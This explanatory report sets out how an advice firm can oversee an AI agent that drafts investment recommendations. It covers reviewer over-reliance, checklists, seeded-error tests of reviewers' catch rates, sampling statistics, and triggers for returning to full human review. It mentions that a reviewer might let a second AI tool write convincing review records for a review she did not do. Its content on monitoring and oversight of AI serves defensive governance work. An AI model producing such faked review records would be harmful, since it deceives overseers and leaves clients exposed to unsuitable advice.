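The reviewer needs the meeting notes, questionnaire and account records as well as the agent's summary of them. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, cites research on clinical records in which language models' summaries contained invented statements in 1.5 percent of cases and omissions in 3.5 percent. A summary can also reverse the meaning of its source without containing any false statements. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably catch agents' errors from outputs alone,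 so the reviewer should also have the log of the agent's steps.

Before the software shows the reviewer the agent's recommendation, she should read the original records and write down what the client wants, when they need money, what they own and how much they can afford to lose. She can then compare the agent's letter with her own notes.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested a similar idea in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. They asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements and judge how likely three defendants were to be guilty. A supposed AI system gave the right verdict in two cases and the wrong one in the third. In that case, 66 percent of the people who judged before seeing the AI's verdict were right, compared with 37 percent of those who judged afterwards.

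The advantage largely disappeared when the first group saw the wrong verdict and had to confirm or change it. Only 43 percent then gave the right answer, not significantly more than the other group's 34 percent. The published counts imply that only 10 of the first group's 74 members adopted the AI's view, while 32 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, also found that the benefit of judging first disappeared once people saw the wrong verdict.

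A reviewer has no medium option, but she can do something similar by approving a doubtful file with a query in the comments. The software should therefore keep the facts she noted on the screen beside the recommendation. If they conflict with the agent's summary, a second reviewer should decide. Agudo and colleagues also suggest that a third party settle disagreements between a person and a machine, although they did not test this. Their participants were not professionals, and noting facts is a smaller task than reaching a verdict, so their study supports this step only indirectly.

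Other experiments on reducing over-reliance on AI give mixed results. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative AI conversations, making people commit to an answer first works more reliably than explaining the AI's advice to them, at least in one-off decisions. But three methods of this general type failed in a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations helped only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. A firm can make checking easier by linking each statement in the letter to the line in the records that supports it. These links don't help reviewers notice facts the letter omits.

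### Use a short list of checks and record the reasons

A list tells the reviewer where to look. It should be short, and most of it should come from mistakes the agent has already made or that have caused harm in similar advice. The invented firm might use these five questions:

- How much money will the client need in the next two years, and when?
- Does the cash left after this recommendation cover it?
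- Which facts in the meeting notes are missing from the agent's summary?
- If the client is giving up a product, what does the old contract cost and guarantee?
- What would make this recommendation wrong for this client?

The reviewer answers each question with an amount, a date or a line from the notes, because ticks would show only that she went through the list. The firm revises the questions as it learns from returned files and complaints.

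*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on how to measure the time AI saves, shows why it matters where a checker looks. In one test, an AI model checked financial briefs, some of which contained one wrong figure. It caught a third of the errors when it could look up one figure in the companies' accounts, and all of them when it could look up nine. The paper warns that this is not direct evidence about people, who may look in the right place and still fail to connect what they read with the recommendation.

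The evidence from financial advice is also indirect. The Australian regulator's list of points for self-managed pension funds looks useful, but nobody tested whether checkers who had it stopped more bad files.

The last question on the firm's list guards against faults nobody has seen before. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which asking people why an AI suggestion might be wrong reduced their over-reliance on it. The most effective methods were often those people found frustrating or cumbersome, so reviewers' complaints about the question are weak evidence against it.

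The reviewer should then record a reason for her decision, including when she approves. Another person can check a specific reason such as "Needs no capital before 2031; pension covers spending", unlike "Suitable for client", which would fit every file. Recording reasons is recommended practice, and it most clearly helps whoever later has to judge the review.

### Set a daily limit before the queue grows

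Suppose the extra notes and checks lengthen an average review from 20 to 24 minutes. A reviewer with six hours could then read 15 files a day, and a limit of 14 would leave her some time for difficult ones. The firm's 20 reviewers could do 280 reviews a day, but its present output requires about 353. The firm could either limit the agent to about 235 drafts a day, which allows for returned files and a few test files, or hire six more reviewers.

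Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer, risk level and period. If work exceeds this maximum, the firm should slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. The invented firm's rule could be that the agent stops taking new cases when more files are waiting than the reviewers can finish by the end of the next day. Reviewers would start with files that have a legal deadline and those of clients who already hold something unsuitable. Nobody would be allowed to shorten the review or raise the limit that day.

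A daily limit on advice files is also recommended practice, but no safe number has been established. The right limit depends on how complicated the files are. A firm should start with a low limit and raise it only if its catch rate does not fall.

### One file under four designs

In another invented case, a 47-year-old electrician has $120,000 in savings. The agent recommends putting $100,000 into a balanced fund and keeping $20,000 in cash, which would cover five months of his spending. The fund is on the approved list, its fees are low and it matches his medium tolerance for loss. According to the agent's summary, he has a steady income and no debts, and plans to take full ownership of his business.

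All of that is true, but the notes from his June meeting also include the line "Buying Marco out in March, price agreed, 45." He needs $45,000 in nine months, and the recommendation would leave him with $20,000.

| What the reviewer does | Result |
|---|---|
| Checks the letter, the fund, the fees and the risk level | Approves, because all these details are correct |
| Also reads the agent's summary | Approves, unless she asks how he will pay for full ownership |
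| Reads the recommendation, and may then open the notes | Returns the file only if she opens the notes and sees what "45" means for his cash |
| Writes down his cash needs from the notes, then sees the recommendation | Has "$45,000, March" beside "$20,000 in cash", and returns the file |

The fund suits him, but the amount is wrong. After setting aside $45,000 for the purchase and $20,000 as a reserve, he has $55,000 to invest. Under the agent's plan, he would have to sell $25,000 of the fund in March. If the fund had fallen 15 percent by then, he would have to sell units that had cost him about $29,400 to raise that $25,000, a loss of about $4,400.

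The last design still depends on the reviewer reading the notes. If she copies the client's needs from the summary to save time, she will write "none" and approve. The software can make copying harder by asking her to mark the line in the notes that supports each answer, or to confirm that she found no such line.

None of these designs would help if the electrician had never mentioned the purchase, or if the transcription tool had missed it. The letter can therefore begin with the facts the advice relies on, including "You do not expect to need this money in the next five years." The electrician could then reply that he is about to buy out his partner, even though he may be a poor judge of the advice itself.

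### What the daily figures can hide

Most of the figures that are easy for a firm to collect measure how busy its reviewers are, and none measure how many errors the reviewers missed. A lack of complaints doesn't measure this either. Under PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), auditors cannot conclude that a control works just because they found no misstatements, and have to test the control itself.

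A high approval rate may mean that the agent is good or that the reviewers are inattentive. Suppose a firm approves 297 of 300 drafts, or 99 percent. If the agent produced 3 unsuitable drafts and the reviewers returned exactly those, the review was perfect. If it produced 15 and the reviewers returned 3 drafts roughly at random, about 15 unsuitable recommendations reached clients.

If a review should take 24 minutes, a median of two minutes per file is a clear warning that files aren't being reviewed properly. A median of 24 minutes is less informative, because reviewers can leave a file open while they answer email. It helps to record which documents they opened and to look at the shortest reviews as well as the median. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a ten-second pause before the final decision reduced over-reliance among people who trusted the AI highly. This gives some support for setting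 a minimum review time, but reviewers can also spend the wait doing nothing.

The firm should track both the average age of files in the queue and the oldest file of each type, because a few annuity files can approach their legal deadline while the average stays low. If the queue suddenly gets shorter with no extra staff, reviewers may have started to skim.

The number of drafts a reviewer returns or edits means little without the reasons. A reviewer who corrects commas in every letter will have a higher count than one who stops a single disastrous investment. The Financial Stability Board suggests investigating both rubber-stamping and cases where people override an agent so often that the agent seems badly out of line with what the firm wants. Some reviewers may handle harder cases, so the firm should compare people who draw files from the same queue.

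**Agreement between two reviewers.** The firm can give some files to two people who don't see each other's decisions. High agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because most files are approved anyway. If each reviewer returned 15 percent of files at random, they would agree on

0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 74.5 percent of files

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the reviewers achieved:

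kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two reviewers agreed on 85 percent of files, kappa would be (0.85 − 0.745) ÷ 0.255, or about 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This helps show whether they share a standard, but two reviewers who both ignore the meeting notes can agree on every file and still be wrong about the electrician.

### Testing reviewers with known bad files

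A seeded-error test measures the catch rate directly. The firm puts files with known faults into the ordinary queue and counts how many the reviewers return. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a paper on how AI companies delegate work to their own agents, gives two American precedents: airport security staff see fictitious weapons in live X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must analyse samples whose results are already known to whoever set the test. The paper reports finding no published test of this kind for the people who review agents' work at AI companies, so an advice firm has no outside figure to compare with its own.

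Suppose the invented firm plants 60 unsuitable files, three a day for four weeks, and its reviewers return 36. The measured catch rate is 60 percent. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a percentage, gives the range of true rates that fit this result:

interval = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the measured rate (0.60), *n* is the number of files (60), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. The result is (0.632 ± 0.128) ÷ 1.064, or about 47 to 71 percent. If the firm repeated the test many times, about 95 percent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. The formula treats the 60 results as independent, but each reviewer contributes several, so the real uncertainty is probably a little larger.

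The firm can conclude that its review is not good enough, because the board's limit requires a catch rate of 87 percent, well above the top of the interval. But it can't say that its reviewers catch more than half of unsuitable files, because the interval includes 50 percent. If they return 40 of 60 next time, that won't prove they have improved. To have a good chance of detecting a real change from 60 to 50 percent, the firm would need about 390 test files in each round, which would take roughly six months at three a day.

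The test also provides almost no information about individual reviewers, because each of the 20 gets only about three test files. Even if all of them had the same true catch rate of 60 percent, about four would return all three files and one would probably return none, so a bonus based on these results would mostly reward luck.

The reviewers return about 13 percent of sound files, so they might also send back 8 of the 60 test files by luck, without noticing the planted fault. The firm can check the recorded reasons to see how often this happened. It should also have someone independent reread a sample of ordinary returns, because reviewers can raise their catch rate by returning more files of every kind.

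Dividing the faults by type may give the most useful result. Suppose reviewers could find 20 of the 60 faults only by reading the meeting notes, and they returned 5 of those files (25 percent) and 31 of the other 40 (78 percent). The firm would then know that its main problem is reviewers missing faults that can only be found in the notes. The overall rate, 60 percent in this test, also depends on the mix of faults. If two-thirds of the agent's real errors were in the notes, the same reviewers would catch only about 43 percent.

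A second reviewer for every file would not solve this. Two people who each catch 60 percent of errors would together catch 84 percent if their mistakes were unrelated, but both tend to miss the same omissions. Based on the separate rates for each type of error, the pair would catch about 78 percent, which is still below the board's requirement and takes twice the work. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) found a similar limit with AI reviewers. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions.

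### Making test files realistic and keeping them from clients

If the planted errors are too obvious, the test makes reviewers look better than they are. If every planted error is a fee with two digits swapped, the firm learns only how well its reviewers check fees. Litvak warns that nobody knows how his planted errors compare with those in real papers. A firm has the same problem until it has collected enough of its agent's own mistakes to make the comparison.

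The firm should take test errors from complaints, audits and independent rereading of approved files, as well as from drafts that reviewers have returned. Returned drafts alone would overrepresent the errors that reviewers are good at catching. At the rates in the example, a third of the agent's unsuitable drafts have errors hidden in the notes, compared with only about 14 percent of the unsuitable drafts that reviewers return. A test with the same mix of errors as the returned drafts would show a catch rate of 70 percent instead of 60.

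To test whether reviewers catch an omission, the firm can remove a fact from the summary and let the agent write the rest of the letter as usual. Editing a finished letter often leaves odd gaps that reveal the test. Two qualified people who don't review in that queue should have plenty of time to assess the result and should agree that it is unsuitable. Reid and colleagues recommend the same approach for old cases, establishing the right answer without time pressure and then measuring how many errors people catch under a normal workload.

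The firm should have safeguards that keep test files from reaching clients without relying on anyone's memory. Each file can use an invented client whose postal address, email and account all belong to the firm, so that a stray letter or order harms nobody. Before releasing any approved file, the software checks its number against a test-file list that reviewers cannot see, and blocks any match. It also intercepts test files that reviewers send back, so that advisers don't waste time correcting them. Someone who isn't a reviewer counts the test files in and out each day and stops all releases if one is missing. The firm then excludes the test files from its client numbers and from its reports to regulators.

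Reviewers should know that the firm runs such tests, but not when, because they may take more care than usual if they know a test is under way. After each decision, the firm can tell the reviewer what the fault was, so the test also serves as training.

Planting test files makes errors more common, which may keep reviewers alert. The effect is small at the invented firm, where three planted files raise the share of unsuitable files only from 5 to 6 percent. With a better agent that made 3 errors a day, the same three files would double that share. A catch rate measured in such a test might fall once the test ended, which is a reason to keep planting files all year.

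### Records that separate real review from routine approval

Because a signature proves little, PCAOB guidance asks auditors to look at the steps a reviewer took, the information she used and what she concluded, and in its worked example the auditor repeats the review. An advice firm should be able to support the same test for any file the examiner picks. It would need to keep:

- the original client records as they stood at the time, with the agent's summary and draft;
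- the agent's version, instructions and logged steps (for generative AI generally, FINRA suggests storing prompts and outputs);
- the reviewer's qualifications, her authority to refuse and the number of files she had that day;
- the facts she noted before she saw the recommendation, with the time and the source of each;
- the documents she opened, her answers to the checks and her reason for the decision;
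- any disagreement, who settled it and what changed in the next draft;
- errors discovered later, with their severity and when the firm found them;
- the results of every seeded-error test, including bad ones, and what the firm did about them;
- the days when work exceeded the limit, and what the firm did.

The original records matter most, because nobody can repeat the review properly without them. An examiner with the electrician's full file can have another qualified person review it and check whether she finds the purchase in March.

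Patterns across files can also show whether a reviewer is doing the work. A reviewer who gives the same reason for 200 approvals, or enters her facts seconds after opening the notes, is probably not reviewing. Detailed reasons are weaker evidence than they used to be, because a language model can write a different, plausible reason for every file. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a paper on tracking how AI companies automate their research, proposes recording how much AI systems helped with each human review. An advice firm should do the same, because a reviewer who lets a second AI tool fill in her facts and reasons will leave a convincing record of a review she did not do.

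## When and how to move from full review to partial review

A firm that starts full review because its agent is weak should decide at the same time what would let it stop. The Financial Stability Board expects many compensating controls to be temporary, but a firm that hasn't agreed when to end one can keep it for years out of caution. The firm can also end it too soon, because twenty reviewers are expensive and somebody will propose having fewer of them after a few months without problems.

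### What has to be true first

Before a firm leaves any files unread, it should be able to answer yes to four questions:

- Has it repaired the weakness that review was covering, or limited the agent to work where that weakness does little harm?
- Does it know how often the agent's drafts are unsuitable before anyone reviews them?
- Do the law and the firm's own promises to clients allow it to leave these files unread?
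- Can it find errors later and undo them before they cost the client much?

Suppose the invented firm's engineers trace most of its unsuitable drafts to lost spending plans, and change how the agent condenses meeting notes. They can test the repair on old notes that mention such plans. If the agent keeps the plan in 100 notes out of 100, it could still be losing about 3 percent of them. (A handy approximation for the upper limit, at 95 percent confidence, is 3 divided by the number of clean trials.)

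They should also run each note several times. Reid and colleagues point out that in many settings an agent's reliability, meaning consistent success over repeated trials, matters more than whether it can do the task at all. An agent that keeps the daughter's flat in nine runs out of ten can do the task, but it will still lose the flat for one such client in ten.

Finding no errors in the files doesn't resolve every weakness. A firm that adopted full review because its supplier disclosed too little still needs the missing information, and should use the contract to require it.

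Whether the law allows partial review is usually the quickest question to settle. American brokers must still approve each variable annuity transaction, and British firms must approve each piece of advice on giving up a guaranteed pension. For most other transactions, FINRA's risk-based system lets American brokers choose which to review.

Some mistakes cost little to undo if the firm finds them early. If it discovers after three weeks that the savings client needs half her money soon, it can sell $40,000 of the share fund and make up any loss, which would be $1,200 if the fund had fallen 3 percent. If nobody checks, she will find out in eighteen months, when the loss may be far larger. A firm that reads fewer files therefore needs other ways to find errors. It could ask clients to confirm the facts behind the advice a month later, or look into every large withdrawal in the first two years.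 But the firm usually can't reverse a pension transfer, however soon it finds the mistake.

### How many clean files are enough

If one in a hundred of an agent's drafts were unsuitable, a run of 299 drafts without an unsuitable one would be unlikely:

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495, or just under 5 percent

A run of 299 files without errors therefore supports the claim, at 95 percent confidence, that the agent's error rate is below 1 percent. The invented firm's board has set the same limit for the advice clients receive.

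The calculation assumes a reader who recognises every unsuitable file. A reader who catches 60 percent would notice only 0.6 per hundred when the true rate is 1 percent, so a clean run is weaker evidence and has to be longer:

files needed = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − error rate × catch rate) = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 0.01 × 0.6) ≈ 498

| Catch rate | Where the figure comes from | Clean files needed |
|---|---|---|
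| 100% | A perfect reader | 299 |
| 60% | The invented firm's reviewers | 498 |
| 47% | The bottom of the range from their seeded-error test | 636 |
| 25% | Faults visible only in the meeting notes | 1,197 |
| 18% | Reviewers who have adjusted to a much better agent | 1,663 |

The last row poses a problem for a firm whose agent has improved, since its run of approvals may be long partly because reviewers have stopped noticing errors. A firm should measure the catch rate again with files containing planted errors while it counts approvals, and use the new figure.

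A file counts as "clean" here if the reviewer found nothing in it that turned out to be unsuitable. The invented firm's reviewers also return 13 percent of sound drafts, so a run of 498 clean files would include about 63 returns, and someone independent would have to decide whether each returned draft was suitable. It may be simpler to give about 300 files to careful assessors who have no queue to clear. At an hour per file, this would take as much time as three days of full review, though even careful assessors miss errors.

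A good agent can fail a test that allows no errors. An agent that produces unsuitable drafts at a true rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of producing 299 suitable drafts in a row. The firm can allow for some errors by reading more files. If the reviewer catches every unsuitable draft, finding one in 473 files or two in 628 supports the same conclusion as finding none in 299. To give the agent with the 0.5 percent rate about an 80 percent chance of passing, the firm would need to read about 1,940 files and accept up to 12 unsuitable drafts.

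The firm has to choose the number before it starts. If it restarts after every failure, an agent with an error rate of exactly 1 percent has about a 40 percent chance of passing at least one of ten attempts. After a failed count, the firm should find and fix the cause before trying again.

Even after a successful count, there can still be many errors. At 300 drafts a day, a 1 percent error rate means 3 unsuitable drafts a day, or 750 in a year of 250 working days.

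### When files do not count separately, and when the count restarts

The formula assumes that the files are independent and that each has the same chance of being unsuitable. An agent's errors often break this assumption because they share causes. If the agent fails only when a client is about to retire abroad, reviewing 299 files from a week with no such clients won't detect that failure.

Files from the same adviser also tend to resemble each other, since one adviser writes full notes and another writes "45". Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample by

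1 + (files per adviser − 1) × correlation between files from the same adviser

With ten files from each adviser and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so the firm would need about 570 files instead of 299. It can avoid most of this increase by choosing files at random over several weeks, across all advisers, products and kinds of client. The invented firm's agent writes 498 drafts in less than two days, but drafts from such a short period would make a poor sample.

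The count restarts when the model changes, because the old files are evidence about a different system. A new model may be better on average and still have a fault that the old one didn't. New instructions, tools or data sources can also introduce faults.

A new product restarts the count only for that product. Good drafts about share funds don't show that the agent understands the surrender charge on an annuity. For a small change, such as a corrected address in the letter, rerunning a few hundred old cases and comparing the results is probably enough. Someone other than the engineer who made the change should decide whether it is small.

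If the firm assesses 20 files a day, counting 498 files takes 25 working days. If the supplier updated its model every month, the firm would be counting permanently. The firm can ask for the right to stay on one version for a year, or it can accept frequent updates and keep reviewing every file.

### Full and partial review at the invented firm

Suppose the invented firm can pick out the 60 riskiest of its 300 daily drafts, and these include 9 of the 15 unsuitable ones. Reviewers spend 40 minutes on each of the 60, and the extra time raises their catch rate to 80 percent. They also read a random tenth of the other 240 drafts, spending 20 minutes on each, with the usual catch rate of 60 percent.

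high-risk files: 60 × 40 minutes = 40 hours; 9 × 0.8 = 7.2 caught

other files: 24 × 20 minutes = 8 hours; 6 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.36 caught

With partial review, the reviewers catch about 7.6 unsuitable drafts a day in 48 hours of work, compared with 9 in 100 hours with full review. Partial review therefore saves 52 hours a day but lets through 1.44 more unsuitable drafts a day, or 360 a year.

The firm could also spend some of the saved time on the other drafts.

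| Review | Hours a day | Caught | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 for 20 minutes | 100 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| 60 riskiest for 40 minutes, and a tenth of the rest | 48 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| 60 riskiest for 40 minutes, and half of the rest | 80 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| 60 riskiest for 40 minutes, and three-quarters of the rest | 100 | 9.9 | 5.1 |

Reading half of the ordinary files is a sensible first step, because it catches as many errors as full review in four-fifths of the time. With the full 100 hours, partial review catches more errors than full review, because reviewers spend their time where the errors are. These hours cover only first readings, and returned drafts would add hours to every row.

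None of these arrangements meets the board's 1 percent limit while the agent gets 5 percent of its drafts wrong, so the firm isn't ready to relax its review. Suppose a repair cuts unsuitable drafts from 15 a day to 3. If the remaining errors are spread in the same way and the catch rates hold, full review would catch 1.8 a day and the 48-hour version 1.5. Full review would then take 52 more hours a day to stop one more error every three or four days. At $60 an hour, preventing each of those extra errors would cost about $10,800, compared with about $2,200 before the repair.

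### If the sorting is poor, or one error is very costly

The comparison depends heavily on how many unsuitable drafts end up among the 60. For the 48-hour version, with the present agent:

| Unsuitable drafts among the 60 | Caught | Escaped |
|---|---|---|
| 3, no better than chance | 3.1 | 11.9 |
| 6 | 5.3 | 9.7 |
| 9 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| 12 | 9.8 | 5.2 |

This version catches as many errors as full review only if the sorting puts at least about 11 of the 15 errors among the 60 files. If the sorting does no better than chance, the firm would be better off reading 144 random files for 20 minutes each, which also takes 48 hours and catches 4.3 errors.

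A firm can only roughly estimate how well it sorts files by risk. In 20 working days, reviewers would find about 144 unsuitable drafts among the high-risk files and about 7 in a random tenth of the others. After adjusting for errors the reviewers miss and files they don't read, that implies about 180 unsuitable drafts in the high-risk group and 117 in the rest, so the sorting puts about 61 percent of unsuitable drafts in the high-risk group. But by chance the count of 7 could easily have been 3 or 14, which gives a plausible range of 43 to 79 percent, so after a month of partial review the firm still wouldn't know whether its sorting was good enough.

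Being in the wrong group matters a great deal to an individual client. The savings client has a modest sum, an approved fund and a matching questionnaire, so her file could easily be classed as ordinary. The chance of a reviewer catching the mistake would then be 10 percent of 60 percent, or 6 percent, compared with 60 percent under full review. If the firm also treats any draft that invests all of a client's savings as high-risk, the chance rises to 80 percent.

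The cost of errors can also change whether partial review is worthwhile. With the present agent, partial review saves the firm about $780,000 a year in reviewers' time. One additional missed error that costs a client $800,000 would exceed that year's saving. The firm keeps the saving while the client bears the loss, at least until she complains, so a board shouldn't treat the two as interchangeable.

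Which files contain the costly errors matters more than the average cost of an error. Compared with full review, the 48-hour version lets through 1.8 fewer errors a day among the high-risk files and 3.2 more among the rest. It therefore reduces the total harm to clients if an error in a high-risk file does at least 1.8 times as much damage as an error in any other file. That may well be the case at a firm that sorts files by the size of the possible loss, but it may not be at one that sorts them by how confident the agent seems.

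### Approving one suggestion for a whole group

Since 6 April 2026, British firms with the right permission have been able to offer targeted support, in which they judge suitability for a group of people instead of for each client. The FCA's *PS25/22* (2025), which introduced the rules, estimates that the markets for advice and guidance underserve about 23 million consumers.

The FCA's *COBS 9B.4 Design of targeted support service* (2026) explains how a firm builds the service. The firm defines a "consumer segment" by a shared situation and, where relevant, by characteristics that a client must or must not have. It then sets one ready-made suggestion for the segment and must have reasonable grounds to think that the suggestion suits an individual in that segment. For example, a firm might define a segment of people who hold far more cash than they need for emergencies, exclude anyone with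 expensive debts or a large purchase planned within five years, and suggest moving some of the cash into a low-cost mixed fund.

The firm will use that suggestion for thousands of people, so a specialist can spend two days on it instead of 20 minutes. But a mistake in it would affect all of them.

The firm still has to check each client. The delivery rule from the FCA (2026) allows a suggestion only if the firm identifies, using reasonable skill and care, that the client fits the segment. The FCA's *COBS 9B Targeted support* (2026) also prohibits making it if the firm knows, or ought reasonably to know, something that indicates the suggestion may not suit the client. This covers relevant information that the firm holds and the team can readily access. It almost certainly includes the notes of a recent meeting, but may not include details from a mortgage application several years ago.

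The savings client's plan to help her daughter should therefore prevent the suggestion. If an agent matches clients to segments and leaves the plan out of its summary, this check will miss the plan just as the reviewer did. International Adviser's *finance firms could face fos complaints for unsuitable targeted support* reports that firms could then face complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and firms.

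An advice firm can't turn its agent's letters into targeted support by relabelling them. A firm giving targeted support has to tell clients that the recommendation is not specific to them and does not rest on a full look at their circumstances. It also may not define a client segment in so much detail that the support resembles ordinary individual advice. The invented firm's agent reads each client's meeting notes and holdings and gives reasons specific to that client, so its letters would almost certainly remain personal recommendations under the usual suitability rules.

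The FCA also keeps some decisions out of targeted support. A firm may suggest considering an annuity, but not a particular one. It may not suggest combining several pensions, because the FCA thinks that needs a more individual assessment. The FCA also thinks targeted support is unlikely to suit investments that are very volatile, are hard to sell or can lose more than the client put in. A firm in any country could use these restrictions as a first draft of its high-risk list.

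### Other ways to lower the risk

**A narrower product range** limits how much damage the agent can do and lets the firm learn faster how well the agent handles each product. *When The Chatbot Becomes The Adviser* (2026), by the Gibraltar law firm Hassans, discusses whether regulators could permit AI advice for defined products or customers and widen the permission as evidence builds. An advice firm can do the same internally, starting with cash accounts and a few mixed funds. But the agent can still recommend an unsuitable product from a short list, which could include the savings client's share fund. The firm must also provide a human adviser for clients who need something outside the range, or the agent will offer them the nearest product it has.

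**Fixed rule checks** are ordinary program code that blocks any draft breaking a set condition. They run on every file, cost almost nothing and never tire. One such rule could be:

most the agent may invest = savings − spending planned within two years − cash reserve

For the electrician who is buying out his business partner, the limit is $120,000 − $45,000 − $20,000 = $55,000, so the rule would block the agent's recommendation to invest $100,000. But if the rule relies on the agent's figures and the agent has recorded his planned spending as zero, the limit becomes $100,000 and the recommendation passes. The firm should ask the client directly for planned spending, on a form the agent cannot edit. Rules also don't account for exceptions, so they will block some good advice, and staff who see many false alarms learn to dismiss the alarms.

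**Delayed execution with a right to cancel** gives the client and the firm time to stop a mistaken order. If the invented firm holds each order for five working days, the savings client loses about $80 in expected growth but can cancel during that time. The Financial Stability Board suggests that firms consider offering customers a way to request human help or a review of AI output. If the firm discovers on Thursday that the agent has been leaving out spending plans since Monday, it can also stop every affected order.

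A client's silence proves very little. She may not open the letter, or may trust it because it reads well. A delay also doesn't protect a client who is advised to keep a bad investment, and it can harm one who urgently needs to sell.

**Software that chooses files for review** can compare all 300 sets of notes with the agent's summaries every day, which the smaller review team would not have time to do. This could improve the sorting enough to make partial review clearly better than full review. But the software may overlook the same things as the agent, especially if both use the same underlying model, and Litvak's AI reviewers all missed some of the same omissions. A "low risk" label may make reviewers less careful with the files in the random sample, so the software should hide the label from them.

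These measures work better together than alone. A rule check that uses the client's own figures would stop the electrician's recommendation, and a five-day delay would give the firm time to find a fault that the rules don't cover. The firm should keep the random sample whatever else it adds, because it is the only part of partial review in which reviewers check cases where nobody expects errors.

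### When to go back to full review

The Financial Stability Board's draft recommends defining triggers for switching between forms of human oversight, based on performance measures or requests from users. A firm should set them before it relaxes its review, when nobody yet has a saving to defend. The invented firm might use these:

| Trigger | What returns to full review | Until |
|---|---|---|
| New model, instructions, tool or data source | Everything the change could affect | A new count succeeds |
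| New product | Recommendations of that product | A count for that product succeeds |
| Five or more unsuitable files in a month's random sample | All files | The firm repairs the cause and a new count succeeds |
| One escaped error that caused, or could have caused, a very large loss | Files of the same kind | The firm knows the cause and has searched past approvals for it |
| A sharp market fall, or a change in tax or pension law | Products and clients it affects | The firm has retested the agent under the new conditions |

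The threshold of five assumes that the repaired agent makes 3 errors a day. Reviewers read 24 random files a day, or 480 in a month of 20 working days, and would usually find one or two unsuitable files in that month. They would find five or more by chance in fewer than 2 months out of 100. If the agent returned to its old rate of 15 errors a day, they would reach five within a month about 84 percent of the time. If its errors only doubled to 6 a day, they would reach five about one time in six.

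The sample is therefore slow to show deterioration, and it rarely detects moderate deterioration at all. A firm can read a larger sample or combine results over several months, but it also needs the triggers that act before any errors appear, such as a change of model. The FCA takes a similar approach in its guidance on targeted support, which includes technological developments and market changes among the factors that determine how often a firm reviews its service.

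If reviewers' catch rate in the seeded-error test falls, the firm should first slow the agent down and find out why. Sending reviewers three times as many files will probably make the problem worse.

Returning to full review also requires enough reviewers. The 48-hour version needs eight reviewers for first readings and about ten once returned drafts are added. A firm that has let the other ten go cannot bring them back in a day. With ten reviewers left, it could do 180 reviews a day, enough for about 150 drafts after allowing for returns, with almost no slack. The firm must either keep enough trained people in other jobs or accept that the agent's output will halve when the trigger is met. The Financial Stability Board's draft describes a kill switch that can move a system from autonomous to human operation in stages, and a cap on drafts is a simple version of that.

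Someone has to be responsible for deciding when to return to full review. That person should be able to order the return without proving that clients have already lost money, and the manager whose budget benefits from partial review should not be able to overrule them.

### Advice that may always need full review

When a type of advice is rare, a firm may never collect enough evidence to stop reviewing every file. If the invented firm's agent drafts two annuity recommendations a day, collecting 299 files takes about 150 working days, or seven months, and the supplier may well have changed the model by then. At one a week, it takes nearly six years. Adding these files to a larger sample of fund recommendations doesn't help, because the agent could be excellent at recommending funds and poor at recommending annuities.

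Some mistakes are also too serious to tolerate even at a rate of 1 percent. If a firm wrongly tells one client in a hundred to give up a guaranteed lifetime income, it harms that client permanently, and good advice to the other 99 doesn't make up for it. The same is true of bad advice to a widow investing the only lump sum she will ever have, or to anyone borrowing against a home to invest. A firm can list such cases by their consequences without knowing how the agent fails.

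The strongest objection to permanent review is that it tends to become a formality. Reviewers who rarely see a bad annuity file are the most likely to miss one, and the legal requirement to sign doesn't make them look harder. The firm can avoid this because it handles few annuity files. Ten a day at two hours each take 20 hours, a fifth of the time the invented firm now spends on first readings. Two hours is enough for a specialist to work out her own recommendation from the client's records before she opens the agent's draft.

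At that point, the agent saves the firm little time on these files. If it doesn't improve the advice either, the firm can have people handle the files and use the agent only to gather the records.
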